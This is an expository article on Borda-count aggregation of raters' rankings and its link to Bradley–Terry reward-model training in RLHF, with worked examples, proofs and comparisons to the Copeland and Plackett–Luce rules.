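# Robustness of Borda-type aggregation of rankings from several raters

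## What is Borda aggregation of raters' rankings?

The Borda count is a method for combining several people's rankings of the same items into one ranking. Each person's ranking gives an item one point for every item ranked below it. Each item's points are added up across people, and the item with the highest total ranks first. Baseball uses versions of the method to choose its Most Valuable Players, and Slovenia uses it to elect two members of its National Assembly.

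Developers of language models face a similar task. They ask raters (people, or sometimes other models) to rank or compare several responses to one prompt, then must combine the raters' conflicting judgments into one score per response for training. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the usual training objectives amount to voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even where the designers meant to take no position on how to weigh disagreement. How much this matters depends in part on the robustness of the Borda count, meaning how much its result changes when a rater misjudges a response, someone adds or removes a response, or different people do the rating.

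### Points for rank and pairwise counts

Most of the theory comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. Voters and candidates in that literature correspond to raters and responses here.

A ranking lists responses from best to worst without ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives three requirements: of any two responses, one ranks above the other; if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C; and no response ranks above itself. A slate is the set of responses to one prompt that the raters rank together, and a profile is the list of all the raters' rankings of one slate. If a rule treats all raters alike, only the number of raters who gave each ranking matters, so a short table of rankings and counts can show the whole profile. Example 1 has five raters and four responses.

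| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |

A scoring rule assigns points to each rank, with a lower rank getting no more points than a higher one, and adds up each response's points over the raters. Plurality voting is the scoring rule that gives one point for first place and none for any other. The Borda count uses equal steps between ranks. With m responses, it gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last, so four responses get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from each rater.

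| Response | Firsts | Seconds | Thirds | Lasts | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

B wins, although three of the five raters put A first.

Head-to-head comparisons give the same totals. The pairwise count N(x, y) is the number of raters who place response x above response y. The Borda score of x is the sum of N(x, y) over every other response y on the slate. Each row of the next table lists one response's pairwise counts against the others.

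| Response | over A | over B | over C | over D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 5 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |

The two forms agree because a rater who puts x in position k out of m gives it m − k points and ranks m − k responses below it. The points x earns from one rater therefore equal the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins in that rater's ranking. Adding up these wins over all raters and grouping them by opponent gives the sum of pairwise counts.

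A table of pairwise counts is therefore enough to compute Borda scores, without the full rankings. Each rater gives one vote per pair of responses, so with n raters and m responses the scores always sum to n × m(m − 1)/2, which is 30 in Example 1. Because this total is fixed, a response can gain points only if others lose them.

In *On elections by ballot*, Borda argued for equal steps in points between successive places. The ranking A, B, C shows that the rater puts B somewhere between A and C, but not which of them B is closer to, so he counted the two gaps as equal. He also gave each place the same value for every rater because he assumed the raters were equals. The value of last place doesn't affect the final order. Borda started from 1 where modern authors start from 0, which would add five points to every response in Example 1 without changing their order.

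The relative size of the steps does matter. Suppose first place is worth 1, last place 0, and second place some value s in between. Then A scores 3 and B scores 2 + 3s, so B beats A whenever second place is worth more than a third of first place. With four responses, the Borda count sets s to two thirds, so B wins. Someone who thinks only the top response really matters would pick a much smaller s, and A would win.

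Borda read his memoir to the Paris Academy of Sciences in July 1784. The Academy printed it that year in its volume for 1781, which is why much of the literature gives the earlier date. He claimed to have presented the ideas in 1770, but Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reports that no historian has found a trace of this in the archives. Borda was criticising plurality voting. In his example, 21 electors give three candidates 8, 7 and 6 first places. The candidate with 8 wins under plurality, but 13 of the electors prefer each of the other two candidates to the winner, who finishes last on Borda's points. The Academy's secretary, the Marquis de Condorcet, summarised the memoir for the same volume. In 1785 he published a far longer work on voting, in which he judged winners by a different standard. According to Barnett, in *The French Connection*, both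 men's works were essentially forgotten until the twentieth century.

### Should A or B win?

Condorcet's standard picks A, which beats each of B, C and D by three raters to two. A response that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time, is called a Condorcet winner. Defenders of the standard hold that such a response best reflects the group's opinion and is stable, since no other response could defeat it in a majority vote between the two. They can also object that C and D affect the result in Example 1. Every rater ranks B above both, so neither is a serious contender for best response, yet without them A would have won the Borda count by 3 points to 2. The economist Eric Maskin defends the Borda count, but in *Arrow’s IIA Condition, May’s Axioms, and the Borda Count* (Maskin, 2020) he grants the appeal of a rule under which opinions about a third option never affect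 the order of two others. Such a rule prevents spoilers, candidates who change the winner by drawing support away from one of the leaders.

The case for B starts with the margins of victory. A beats each of the others by one vote, while B loses to A by one vote and beats C and D unanimously. No rater ranks B lower than second, but two of the five rank A last. Condorcet's standard depends only on who wins each contest, while the Borda count also depends on the margin.

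Maskin adds an argument about strength of preference. In Example 1, the three raters who prefer A to B rank nothing between them, whereas the two who prefer B to A rank C and D in between. Suppose that, as far as an outside observer knows, each rater's valuations of the responses are independent random draws from one distribution. Then the expected gap between two responses is wider when others rank between them. If the draws are uniform between 0 and 1, four of them divide that interval into five parts of equal expected length. The three raters then favour A over B by an expected 1/5 each, or 3/5 in all, and the other two favour B over A by an expected 3/5 each, or 6/5 in all, which puts B well ahead. The argument's weakness is the assumption of independence. If C and D are lightly reworded copies of B, an observer learns almost nothing from their position about how much a rater dislikes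 A.

Another defence of the Borda count comes from the mathematician Donald Saari. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Condorcet's example of 81 voters, in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101. Thirty of these voters split evenly over the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Three more split evenly over the reverse cycle. Each group is symmetrical between the candidates, so Saari treats the votes within it as cancelling out. Of the 48 voters who remain, 28 put B first and 20 put A first. This is a good argument for anyone who sees the symmetrical groups as ties. But the larger group prefers A to B by 20 to 10, and A's majority over B depends on it, so a defender of Condorcet has a reason to refuse the cancellation. No rule can satisfy both sides, because Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that a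 rule which always elects the Condorcet winner must sometimes change its result when such a symmetrical group joins.

A Condorcet winner can never finish last under Borda's count, because more than half of the raters prefer it in each of its m − 1 contests, which always puts its Borda score above the average for the slate (7.5 in Example 1). Borda worked out how many first places a plurality winner needs to be sure of winning under his count. In the worst case for the leader, every rater who does not put it first puts it last and puts the same rival first, while the leader's supporters all put that rival second. The leader still wins if its share of first places exceeds (m − 1)/m, or three quarters on a slate of four. Example 1 has this worst-case form, and A's share is only three fifths, so A loses. If four of the five raters put A first, it would win by 12 points to 11.

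There may also be no Condorcet winner. If three raters give the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count gives each response 3 points, so they tie.

Philosophers and economists have not settled which standard is right. For language models, the answer seems to depend on why the raters disagree. If two raters put A last because it misled or insulted them, B is the safer response to train towards. But if A is a distinctive answer that readers either love or hate, B may merely be dull. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours the compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, and that its critics say it gives bland responses a systematic advantage.

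### From rankings to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use raters' judgments to train a language model. Raters compare several responses to a prompt two at a time or rank them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a standard pipeline in which developers often convert each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, so the five rankings in Example 1 yield 30. A response's Borda score is the number of pairs in which it is preferred. In Example 1, B scores 12 and A scores 9.

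The next step fits a reward model to the pairs. This is a network that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score r. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that x beats y is 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))), the logistic function of the difference in score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. It does so by minimising, summed over all pairs, the quantity

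log(1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))).

This formula does not depend on which rater made the choice. The same two scores must fit both the three choices of A over B and the two of B over A, so the fit is a compromise. Under certain exact conditions, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

Developers then train the language model to write responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. In the idealised solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. If B's reward exceeds A's by 0.5, training with β = 2 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 2.7, and training with β = 10 multiplies them by about 148. An aggregation error that looks minor in the reward model may therefore noticeably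 change what the language model writes.

Real data are much sparser than the data in Example 1. Raters see only a small sample of the possible responses, they are a small subset of the people who will use the model, and one network must learn to score responses to all prompts, including prompts no rater saw. Using Borda scores for a single slate lets us study the aggregation step without these complications.

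### What can change the result

The smallest disturbance to a profile is an adjacent swap, in which one rater exchanges two neighbouring responses. It moves one point from one response to the other. If one of the raters with the ranking B, C, D, A had put A above D, A would have 10 points and D would have 1. The natural measure of robustness against swaps is the worst case, meaning the fewest swaps that can change the winner.

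Raters make random, unintended errors when they get tired, misread, or find two responses too close to call. One rater's error in favour of a response may offset another's error against it. The useful measure of robustness to these errors is therefore the probability that a group of a given size, with a given error rate, still picks the winner it would have chosen without errors.

Changing the set of responses can change the result even when every rater's opinion stays the same. Developers may sample one more response or drop a near-duplicate, and the scores shift because responses then have more or fewer others ranked below them. In Example 1, B loses its lead this way when C and D are removed.

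Changing the raters can also change the result, even if the slate stays the same and no rater has made a mistake. Without the two raters who put A last, A would beat B by 9 points to 6. If a rater with the ranking B, C, D, A instead replaced one of the three who favour A, A would drop to third, behind B and C. Theorists study such changes in two settings. With a variable population, a rule must handle any number of raters, and conditions can specify what should happen when two groups merge. With a fixed population, the set of raters never changes, so no condition on the rule can refer to adding or merging raters. The conditions that single out the Borda count therefore differ between the two settings.

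## When does a reward model rank responses by Borda score?

A reward model fitted to the raters' pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks the responses on a slate in exactly their Borda order if every pair counts equally, each response's score can vary freely, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. The proof takes a few lines of calculus and uses each condition.

### The proof

Write σ(t) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If n raters rank one slate, the loss over all their pairs is

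L(r) = Σ N(x, y) · log(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different responses x and y. Changing r(x) affects only the comparisons that involve x. Each comparison x won against y adds σ(r(x) − r(y)) − 1 to the slope of L in r(x), and each comparison it lost to y adds σ(r(x) − r(y)). Since x and y meet n times, the slope is

n · Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) − Σ N(x, y),

with both sums over the other responses y. The second sum is the Borda score of x. At a minimum the slope is zero for every response, which gives

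n · Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Borda score of x.

The left side is the expected number of wins for x if the fitted scores were true. So at the minimum, each response's expected wins equal its observed wins.

Now add n/2 to both sides, as if x also met itself n times and won half of those meetings. The left side becomes the value at t = r(x) of the function

F(t) = n · Σ σ(t − r(z)),

where z runs over the whole slate, x included. F is the same function for every response, and it rises with t because each of its terms does. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score, and two responses with equal Borda scores have equal fitted scores. The loss is convex, so any point where all the slopes vanish is a minimum. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so one of them can be set to 0.

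The theorem holds even when raters don't choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which three responses form a cycle, each beating the next in two thirds of comparisons. No Bradley–Terry scores can produce these rates. Odds of 2 to 1 require a score difference of log 2, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around a cycle always add up to 0. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. This matches the Borda tie, as the theorem requires, although every predicted probability is wrong.

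### From chess players to raters

*Systemic Testing on Bradley-Terry Model against Nonlinear Ranking Hierarchy* traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in 1929 to rate chess players. His work already contains the equality of expected and observed wins. Halpern and colleagues list others who rediscovered it, including Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and note that all the early versions assume the model is true. The result is then unsurprising, because a stronger player wins more often on average. They credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the statement closest to the modern one, which drops that assumption.

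Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the theorem into reward learning. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instruction the rater was following. For example, Anthropic's public preference data combine comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and a model trained on both is not given the objective behind each comparison. The theorem covers all hidden context, so the Borda count can aggregate over objectives or passing moods as well as over people.

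Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot give less information about the grant, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a lot. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would instead recover the average benefit, in which a large loss to a few people can outweigh a small gain to many. Pairwise choices don't show how large each gain or loss is, so the problem comes partly from the data and not only from the Borda count.

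### Example 1 as a reward model

For the five raters and four responses of Example 1, solving the equations numerically gives the scores below. The predicted shares in each row add up to the response's Borda score divided by five.

| Response | Fitted score | over A | over B | over C | over D | Sum | Borda score ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 1.80 | 1.8 |
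| B | 0.78 | 0.69 | – | 0.78 | 0.93 | 2.40 | 2.4 |
| C | −0.49 | 0.38 | 0.22 | – | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| D | −1.87 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The model ranks the responses B, A, C, D, as Borda does. But it gives B a 69% chance of beating A, although only 40% of the raters prefer B to A. The model has only three score differences to fit six pairs. All five raters put B above C and D, which raises B's score, while A beats each of those responses by only three to two. The fit matches B's total wins by predicting too few against C and D and too many against A.

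This error carries over into the language model. If the reward model were fitted only to the comparisons between A and B, it would score B 0.41 below A, and training with β = 2 would multiply the odds of B against A by 0.44. Training on the scores from the full slate instead multiplies those odds by about 4.8.

An and Du suggest that this kind of aggregation helps explain why some chat models read like "the safe average", which people usually attribute to safety tuning. Response B fits that description because no rater placed it below second. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models trained on the same labels under different aggregation rules.

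### Which pairs the raters compare

In Example 1, each rater compares every pair once. Developers' data rarely look like this, but the theorem still holds in one important case, when both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, for instance because the same language model wrote them. Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then follow a weighted Borda score, which is the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn opponent, so common opponents count for more than rare ones.

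The weights can change the winner. In Example 1, B owes its lead to C and D, so A overtakes B as soon as C and D together make up less than a fifth of the draws. The raters' opinions stay the same, and only the habits of the model that writes the responses have changed. (Several near-duplicates of one response have a similar effect, because together they add to its weight.)

The theorem does not hold in general unless pair frequencies come from independent draws. If the raters in Example 1 compared A with B more than four times as often as each of the other pairs, A would rank first. At exactly four times as often, A and B tie with 18 wins each. When responses meet different opponents, even the share of comparisons a response won doesn't determine its rank, because the fit gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based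 Large Language Model Alignment* points out that most responses in practice are compared with only a few others, so an equal weight for every pair is an idealisation.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the order departs from the Borda count in one such setting. In it, a language model predicts what will happen when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object it should not touch. The 12 possible outcomes differ in where the cube ends up, whether it drops and whether anything touches the object. The simulation runs each layout and push under 80 combinations of friction, control delay and position error, which gives the exact frequency of every outcome.

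Training then uses comparisons between two candidate outcomes. A judge, which is a fixed rule, picks the candidate closer to the outcome that occurred. That outcome acts as the rater, since it determines which candidate wins and is hidden from the model. Both candidates come from a mixture with 80% weight on the model's initial prediction and 20% on a uniform distribution over the 12 outcomes. Training ignores ties.

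The Bradley–Terry order differed from the Borda order in 107 (70%) of the 153 training conditions in which a hazard (a drop or a contact) was possible but not certain.

This is strong evidence against using the plain Borda count to predict a fit when candidates come mostly from the model itself. It does not contradict the theorem, because two features of the design can each produce the departures. Drawing some outcomes more often changes the weights on opponents, which would still leave a weighted Borda order. Dropping the ties may not leave even that, because it removes more comparisons for some pairs than for others, so the remaining comparisons no longer have the frequencies of independent draws. A different order among 12 outcomes also need not mean a different winner.

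The same experiment shows that the theorem guarantees little about the size of the scores. Before training on the comparisons, the model put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred in the given condition. After Bradley–Terry training, it put 39% to 43% there. An outcome wins a comparison by being closer to the truth than its rival, so one that never happens can still win often. Even with candidates drawn uniformly, the best possible fit put about 38% on such outcomes. A second model, trained on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule, stayed below 1%. Using that loss requires knowing exactly how the judge decides, which nobody knows for human raters.

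### Free scores, a finite minimum and the logistic curve

The proof sets the slope to zero separately for each response, so it assumes each score can change independently of the others. In a real reward model, one network computes all the scores from shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that no rule restricted to rewards linear in the responses' features can reproduce the Borda count. Large networks are more flexible, but their scores are still tied together, which can matter a lot when data is sparse.

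The loss must also have a minimum at finite scores. It has none if the slate splits into two groups such that no member of the first ever loses to a member of the second. Raising the whole first group by any amount then lowers the loss a little further. Without the two raters who put A last, Example 1 is such a case: the remaining three agree on A, B, C, D, and the gaps between the scores grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. The condition at the minimum becomes

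n · Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) + λ · r(x) = Borda score of x.

The left side still rises with r(x), so the proof goes through and the order is still Borda's.

Stopping early also preserves the Borda order in the ideal case, where training starts from equal free scores and takes very small steps, because whenever two responses have equal scores, the next step favours the one with more wins. But the gaps between scores depend on λ or on when training stops, and so does the strength of the later push towards the top response.

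The logistic curve σ matters because it gives every difference between observed and expected wins the same weight in the slope. With another curve G, each difference is multiplied by G′/(G(1 − G)), evaluated at the score gap. This factor is always 1 for the logistic curve. For the normal curve, which Thurstone used for comparisons in 1927, it grows as the gap widens, so results against much weaker responses count for more. Suppose three raters rank the responses X, Y, Z, one ranks them Y, X, Z and one ranks them Y, Z, X. X and Y both have 7 Borda points and get equal logistic scores. A fit with the normal curve puts Y ahead because all five raters prefer Y to the weak response Z, while only four prefer X to Z.

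Even with the logistic curve, a different fitting method can rank items differently from their Borda scores. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) rank language models for leaderboards and treat Borda scores and Bradley–Terry scores as separate quantities to estimate. They define Bradley–Terry scores by a least-squares fit to the log-odds of each pair. When every pair is present, this fit ranks items by their average log-odds, which can give a different order from their average chance of winning. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time and Z 80% of the time, while Y beats Z 99% of the time. X has the higher Borda score, by 1.40 to 1.39. But the least-squares fit ranks Y first, because X's log-odds add up to 1.79 and Y's to 4.19. Y's total is so much higher because log-odds grow very fast as a win rate approaches 100%. Reward-model training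 uses maximum likelihood, which makes expected wins equal observed wins, a property the least-squares fit lacks.

### Labels by majority vote

Developers can get a different rule from the same loss by taking a majority vote on each pair and using one label for the winner instead of every rater's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments do this on purpose and treat the minority's choices as noise.

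The theorem still applies to the new labels, so the reward model now ranks responses by the number of pairs in which a majority preferred them. This is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. In Example 1, A wins three majority contests, B two, C one and D none, so the reward model ranks them A, B, C, D. A Condorcet winner always comes first, since it alone wins all m − 1 of its contests. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a favourite colour. Their rankings are those of Example 1 without D, and majority labels reverse the Borda order of the top two colours in the same way.

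The drawback is that the size of a majority no longer counts, so B's unanimous wins over C and D don't help it against A. This loses little if the disagreement is noise, but if the raters want different things, the training data omits the minority's preferences.

### One rater per comparison

RLHF works well in practice, although in theory it fails nearly every majority condition in social choice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the way developers collect labels explains this discrepancy. Usually only one person judges each pair of responses, because a second rater for each comparison would double the cost. Under that assumption, the paper proves that the reward model scores a response highest if it wins all its comparisons, and that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

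Both follow from the Borda theorem. With one label per pair, a response's Borda score is simply the number of pairs it won, which is also its Copeland score. A response that won all m − 1 of them must come first. (Such a response never loses, so the loss has no finite minimum and the result needs the penalty or an early stop.)

The key assumption is that every win rate is 0 or 1. A "majority" on a pair is then one person, and a "Condorcet winner" is a response that won every comparison in which it was labeled, so neither is much evidence of what most raters prefer. Suppose that a randomly chosen rater from Example 1 labels each of the six pairs, with a new draw for each pair. A wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. B wins all three of its comparisons with probability 40%, because only the one with A is uncertain. In the remaining 38% of cases, responses tie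 for first place. So A finishes alone in first place about half as often as B, even though a majority prefers A to every other response.

Pooling labels across similar prompts makes a reward model rank responses by Borda score again. The model learns from many prompts at once, and if it scores a thousand similar prompts in much the same way, the single labels on those prompts combine into the original table of pairwise counts, where A beats B about 60% of the time and B always beats C. The guarantee that Xiao and colleagues derive holds for a prompt that the network can score independently of the others, but networks are useful because they generalize across prompts.

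How raters work also limits the result. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 description of its procedure, in which each rater was given four to nine responses to rank, which yield 6 to 36 pairs. They allow one person's pairs to form a cycle because, as far as they know, nothing requires a strict ranking. But when a single rater ranks all the responses in a slate, the pairs can't form a cycle, and the theorem guarantees only that the model will reproduce that rater's ranking. Where raters see just two responses per prompt, as in some public datasets, the Borda count and majority rule always agree on that prompt.

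The paper's stronger recommendation is for data with several raters per pair. It proves that if the raters give complete rankings, majority-vote labels make the reward model satisfy the majority conditions studied in the paper. This approach does not treat a single label as a majority. It is a real option for a developer who wants Condorcet's standard, but it does not help one who preferred B in the first place.

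### Fitting whole rankings

A developer with complete rankings need not split them into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks. The rater picks the best response from the whole slate, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each pick falls on a response with probability proportional to e^r. The chance of the ranking A, B, C, D is

e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C)) + e^(r(D))) × e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C)) + e^(r(D))) × e^(r(C)) / (e^(r(C)) + e^(r(D))).

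Fitting this to Example 1 by maximum likelihood gives scores of 0 for A, 1.31 for B, 0.24 for C and −0.99 for D. The resulting order is B, C, A, D, which differs from both Borda's and Copeland's. A drops to third, below C, although three of the five raters ranked A above C.

This happens because, at the minimum of this loss, the number of times a response is picked equals the number expected over the rounds in which it was still available. A first place counts as one pick, but as three wins if the ranking is split into pairs. A response ranked last is passed over in three rounds and gets no pick. C gets a pick from all five raters, and A from only three.

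Researchers sometimes use both methods on the same data. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* models people's rankings of three paths with pick probabilities of this form and also reports average Borda scores as a summary and a visual check on the fit. If the two orders disagree, as they do in Example 1, part of the result depends on the choice of loss. The formulas are identical for two responses, so the choice matters only when raters rank three or more.

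## What singles out Borda when groups of raters can be merged?

The Borda count is the only rule that treats all responses alike, picks a lone rater's first choice, declares a complete tie when every pair of responses ties, and keeps the winners two groups share when those groups merge. H. Peyton Young proved this in 1974, in *An axiomatization of Borda's rule*.

His theorem assumes that the set of raters can vary. When the set is fixed, other conditions, such as balancedness, replace those about merging groups. The rule selects a set of responses, which has more than one member if there is a tie.

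### Four conditions for a scoring rule

A broader result covers all scoring rules, which add up points for rank. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) recounts how Smith in 1973 and Young in 1975 derived these rules from four conditions. Smith's version is for rules that rank all the responses, and Young's is for rules that choose winners.

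Anonymity means that the result depends only on how many raters gave each ranking, so a rule that counts a senior rater's points twice is not anonymous. Neutrality means that if the responses swap names, the same names are swapped in the result. A rule that gives the response named A a bonus point from every rater is not neutral.

Reinforcement means that if two separate groups choose some of the same responses, the merged group chooses exactly those shared responses. The Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, violates this. Without response D, three of the five raters in Example 1 rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Copeland chooses A, which beats both others by 3 to 2. In a second group of six, two raters rank B, A, C, two rank A, C, B and two rank C, B, A. Each response wins one majority contest and loses one, so Copeland chooses all three. Reinforcement therefore requires the merged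 group to choose A alone. But among the eleven raters, B beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so Copeland chooses B.

Continuity means that if one group chooses a single response, enough copies of that group will outweigh any other group. A rule that uses Borda scores and breaks ties by the number of first places violates continuity. If two raters rank X, Y, Z and one ranks Y, Z, X, then X and Y tie with 4 points each, and X wins on first places. If one more rater joins with the ranking Y, X, Z, then Y wins by one point, even if the first group is copied a million times, because X and Y remain tied within those copies.

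Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because a response with the highest total in both groups has the highest total in the merged group, and a response that fell short in either group falls short overall. The converse is harder to prove and requires a geometric argument. Each group is represented by the number of raters who gave each possible ranking. By reinforcement, adding two groups that both choose x gives another group that chooses x, so the groups that choose x form a convex region. Flat boundaries separate the regions of different responses. Each boundary corresponds to a linear equation in the numbers of raters, which amounts to a fixed number of points for each ranking. Neutrality then makes the points depend only on a response's rank.

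The four conditions don't require a higher rank to get more points. As Skowron and colleagues point out, Young's scoring rules may give more points to a lower place, so a rule that chooses the response with the most last places also meets the conditions. Another condition is needed to exclude such rules.

### Young's theorem

Young's 1974 theorem keeps neutrality and reinforcement and adds two conditions. Faithfulness means that with only one rater, the rule chooses that rater's top response. Cancellation means that if every pair of responses ties in pairwise counts, all the responses tie. Anonymity and continuity follow from these four conditions, so they need not be assumed.

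Plurality voting satisfies all of Young's conditions except cancellation. Suppose one rater ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A. Each pair ties at one to one, so cancellation requires a three-way tie, but plurality chooses A and C and rejects B, which has no first places. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, A and C score 1 each and B scores 2s. The three tie only if s is one half, so with three responses, only equally spaced points satisfy cancellation. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, call cancellation the most critical of Young's conditions for identifying the Borda rule.

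Cancellation is also open to objection. A developer who wants at least some users to love the output has a reason to prefer A or C, because B is the only one that nobody ranks first. Under cancellation, that reason can't count. Supporters of Condorcet don't object to cancellation, since they also work from pairwise counts.

Faithfulness narrows the choice of rule much less than the other three conditions do together. Bubboloni and Gori (2024), in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*, prove that those three conditions leave only three rules: the Borda count, its reverse (which chooses the lowest score), and the rule under which everything always ties. A single profile on which the rule agrees with Borda and differs from the other two is therefore enough to identify it as Borda.

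### Why the cycles drop out

The margin of x over y is M(x, y) = N(x, y) − N(y, x). The first step of the proof shows that the chosen responses depend only on the margins. Suppose groups P and Q have the same margins, and let P′ be a group with the rankings of P reversed. Every pair of responses ties when P′ is merged with either P or Q, so by cancellation both mergers choose every response. By reinforcement, merging a group with one that chooses every response leaves the first group's result unchanged. Merging all three groups therefore gives the same result as Q alone, because P and P′ together choose every response, and the same result as P alone, because Q and P′ together do too. So P and Q choose the same responses.

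Margins add up when groups merge, which opens the way to linear algebra. 長久 (2022), in *ボルダルールの公理化定理に関して*, reconstructs Young's argument in this form, first extending the rule to a whole linear space and then connecting it to Borda scores. Let β(x) be the sum of x's margins over all the other responses. With n raters and m responses it equals twice the Borda score minus n(m − 1), so it gives the same order. Every margin then splits into two parts:

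M(x, y) = (β(x) − β(y))/m + C(x, y).

The first part depends only on Borda scores. The second part, C, sums to zero for each response, so a response's gains against some opponents equal its losses against others, and C consists entirely of cycles.

Without D, the five raters in Example 1 give Borda scores of 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. The corresponding values of β are 2, 4 and −6. The raters' margins split as follows.

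| Pair | Margin | Borda part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |

The Borda part favours B over A. A's majority over B comes entirely from the cycle.

Neutrality disposes of the cycle. Consider three raters with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three rankings, so the chosen set must also survive the renaming. Only the full set does, so all three responses tie. On larger slates the same argument works for any cycle that passes through every response, and such cycles can be combined to make any cyclic part. Reinforcement then allows us to remove the cycles without changing the result. (Fractions such as 5/3 cause no difficulty, because copying every rater the same number of times also leaves the result unchanged.)

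The remaining step is to show that the rule chooses the response with the highest Borda score. Suppose A leads B and B leads C. The Borda part is then the sum of two simple groups. In the first, every rater puts A first, and B and C tie. By faithfulness and reinforcement, the rule chooses A for this group. In the second, every rater puts C last, and A and B tie. By neutrality, the rule must treat A and B alike, so it chooses A and B, C alone, or all three. Suppose its choice included C. In the reversed group, every rater puts C first, so the rule chooses C alone. Merging the two groups would then make C the sole winner by reinforcement, but cancellation requires a complete tie. The rule must therefore choose A and B for the second group. Only A is chosen for both simple groups, so A wins by reinforcement.

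The proof clarifies the dispute over Saari's defence of the Borda count, which relies on symmetrical groups of raters cancelling out. Any rule that treats all raters equally and all responses equally must declare a tie when such a group is taken alone. Anyone who accepts that tie but denies that adding the group to a larger set of raters leaves the result unchanged is rejecting reinforcement.

The Bradley–Terry fit to complete rankings drops the cycles too, since the raters' choices enter it only through the Borda scores.

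### Whole rankings, inconsistent raters and other labels

Reward models need a ranking of all the responses, but a rater who labels pairs one at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981) allow such cycles. Each rater need only pick a winner in every pair, but the rule must still rank all the responses. They compare each rater to one round of a tournament in which every player meets every other.

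The only rule that satisfies neutrality, cancellation, reinforcement for pairs, and monotonicity ranks responses by their total pairwise wins. Reinforcement, restated for pairs, means that if two groups both rank a at least as high as b, the merged group must do so too, and must rank a strictly higher if either group did. Monotonicity, which replaces faithfulness, means that if a ranks at least as high as b, and one rater then changes a single judgment so that a beats some third response, a must rank strictly above b.

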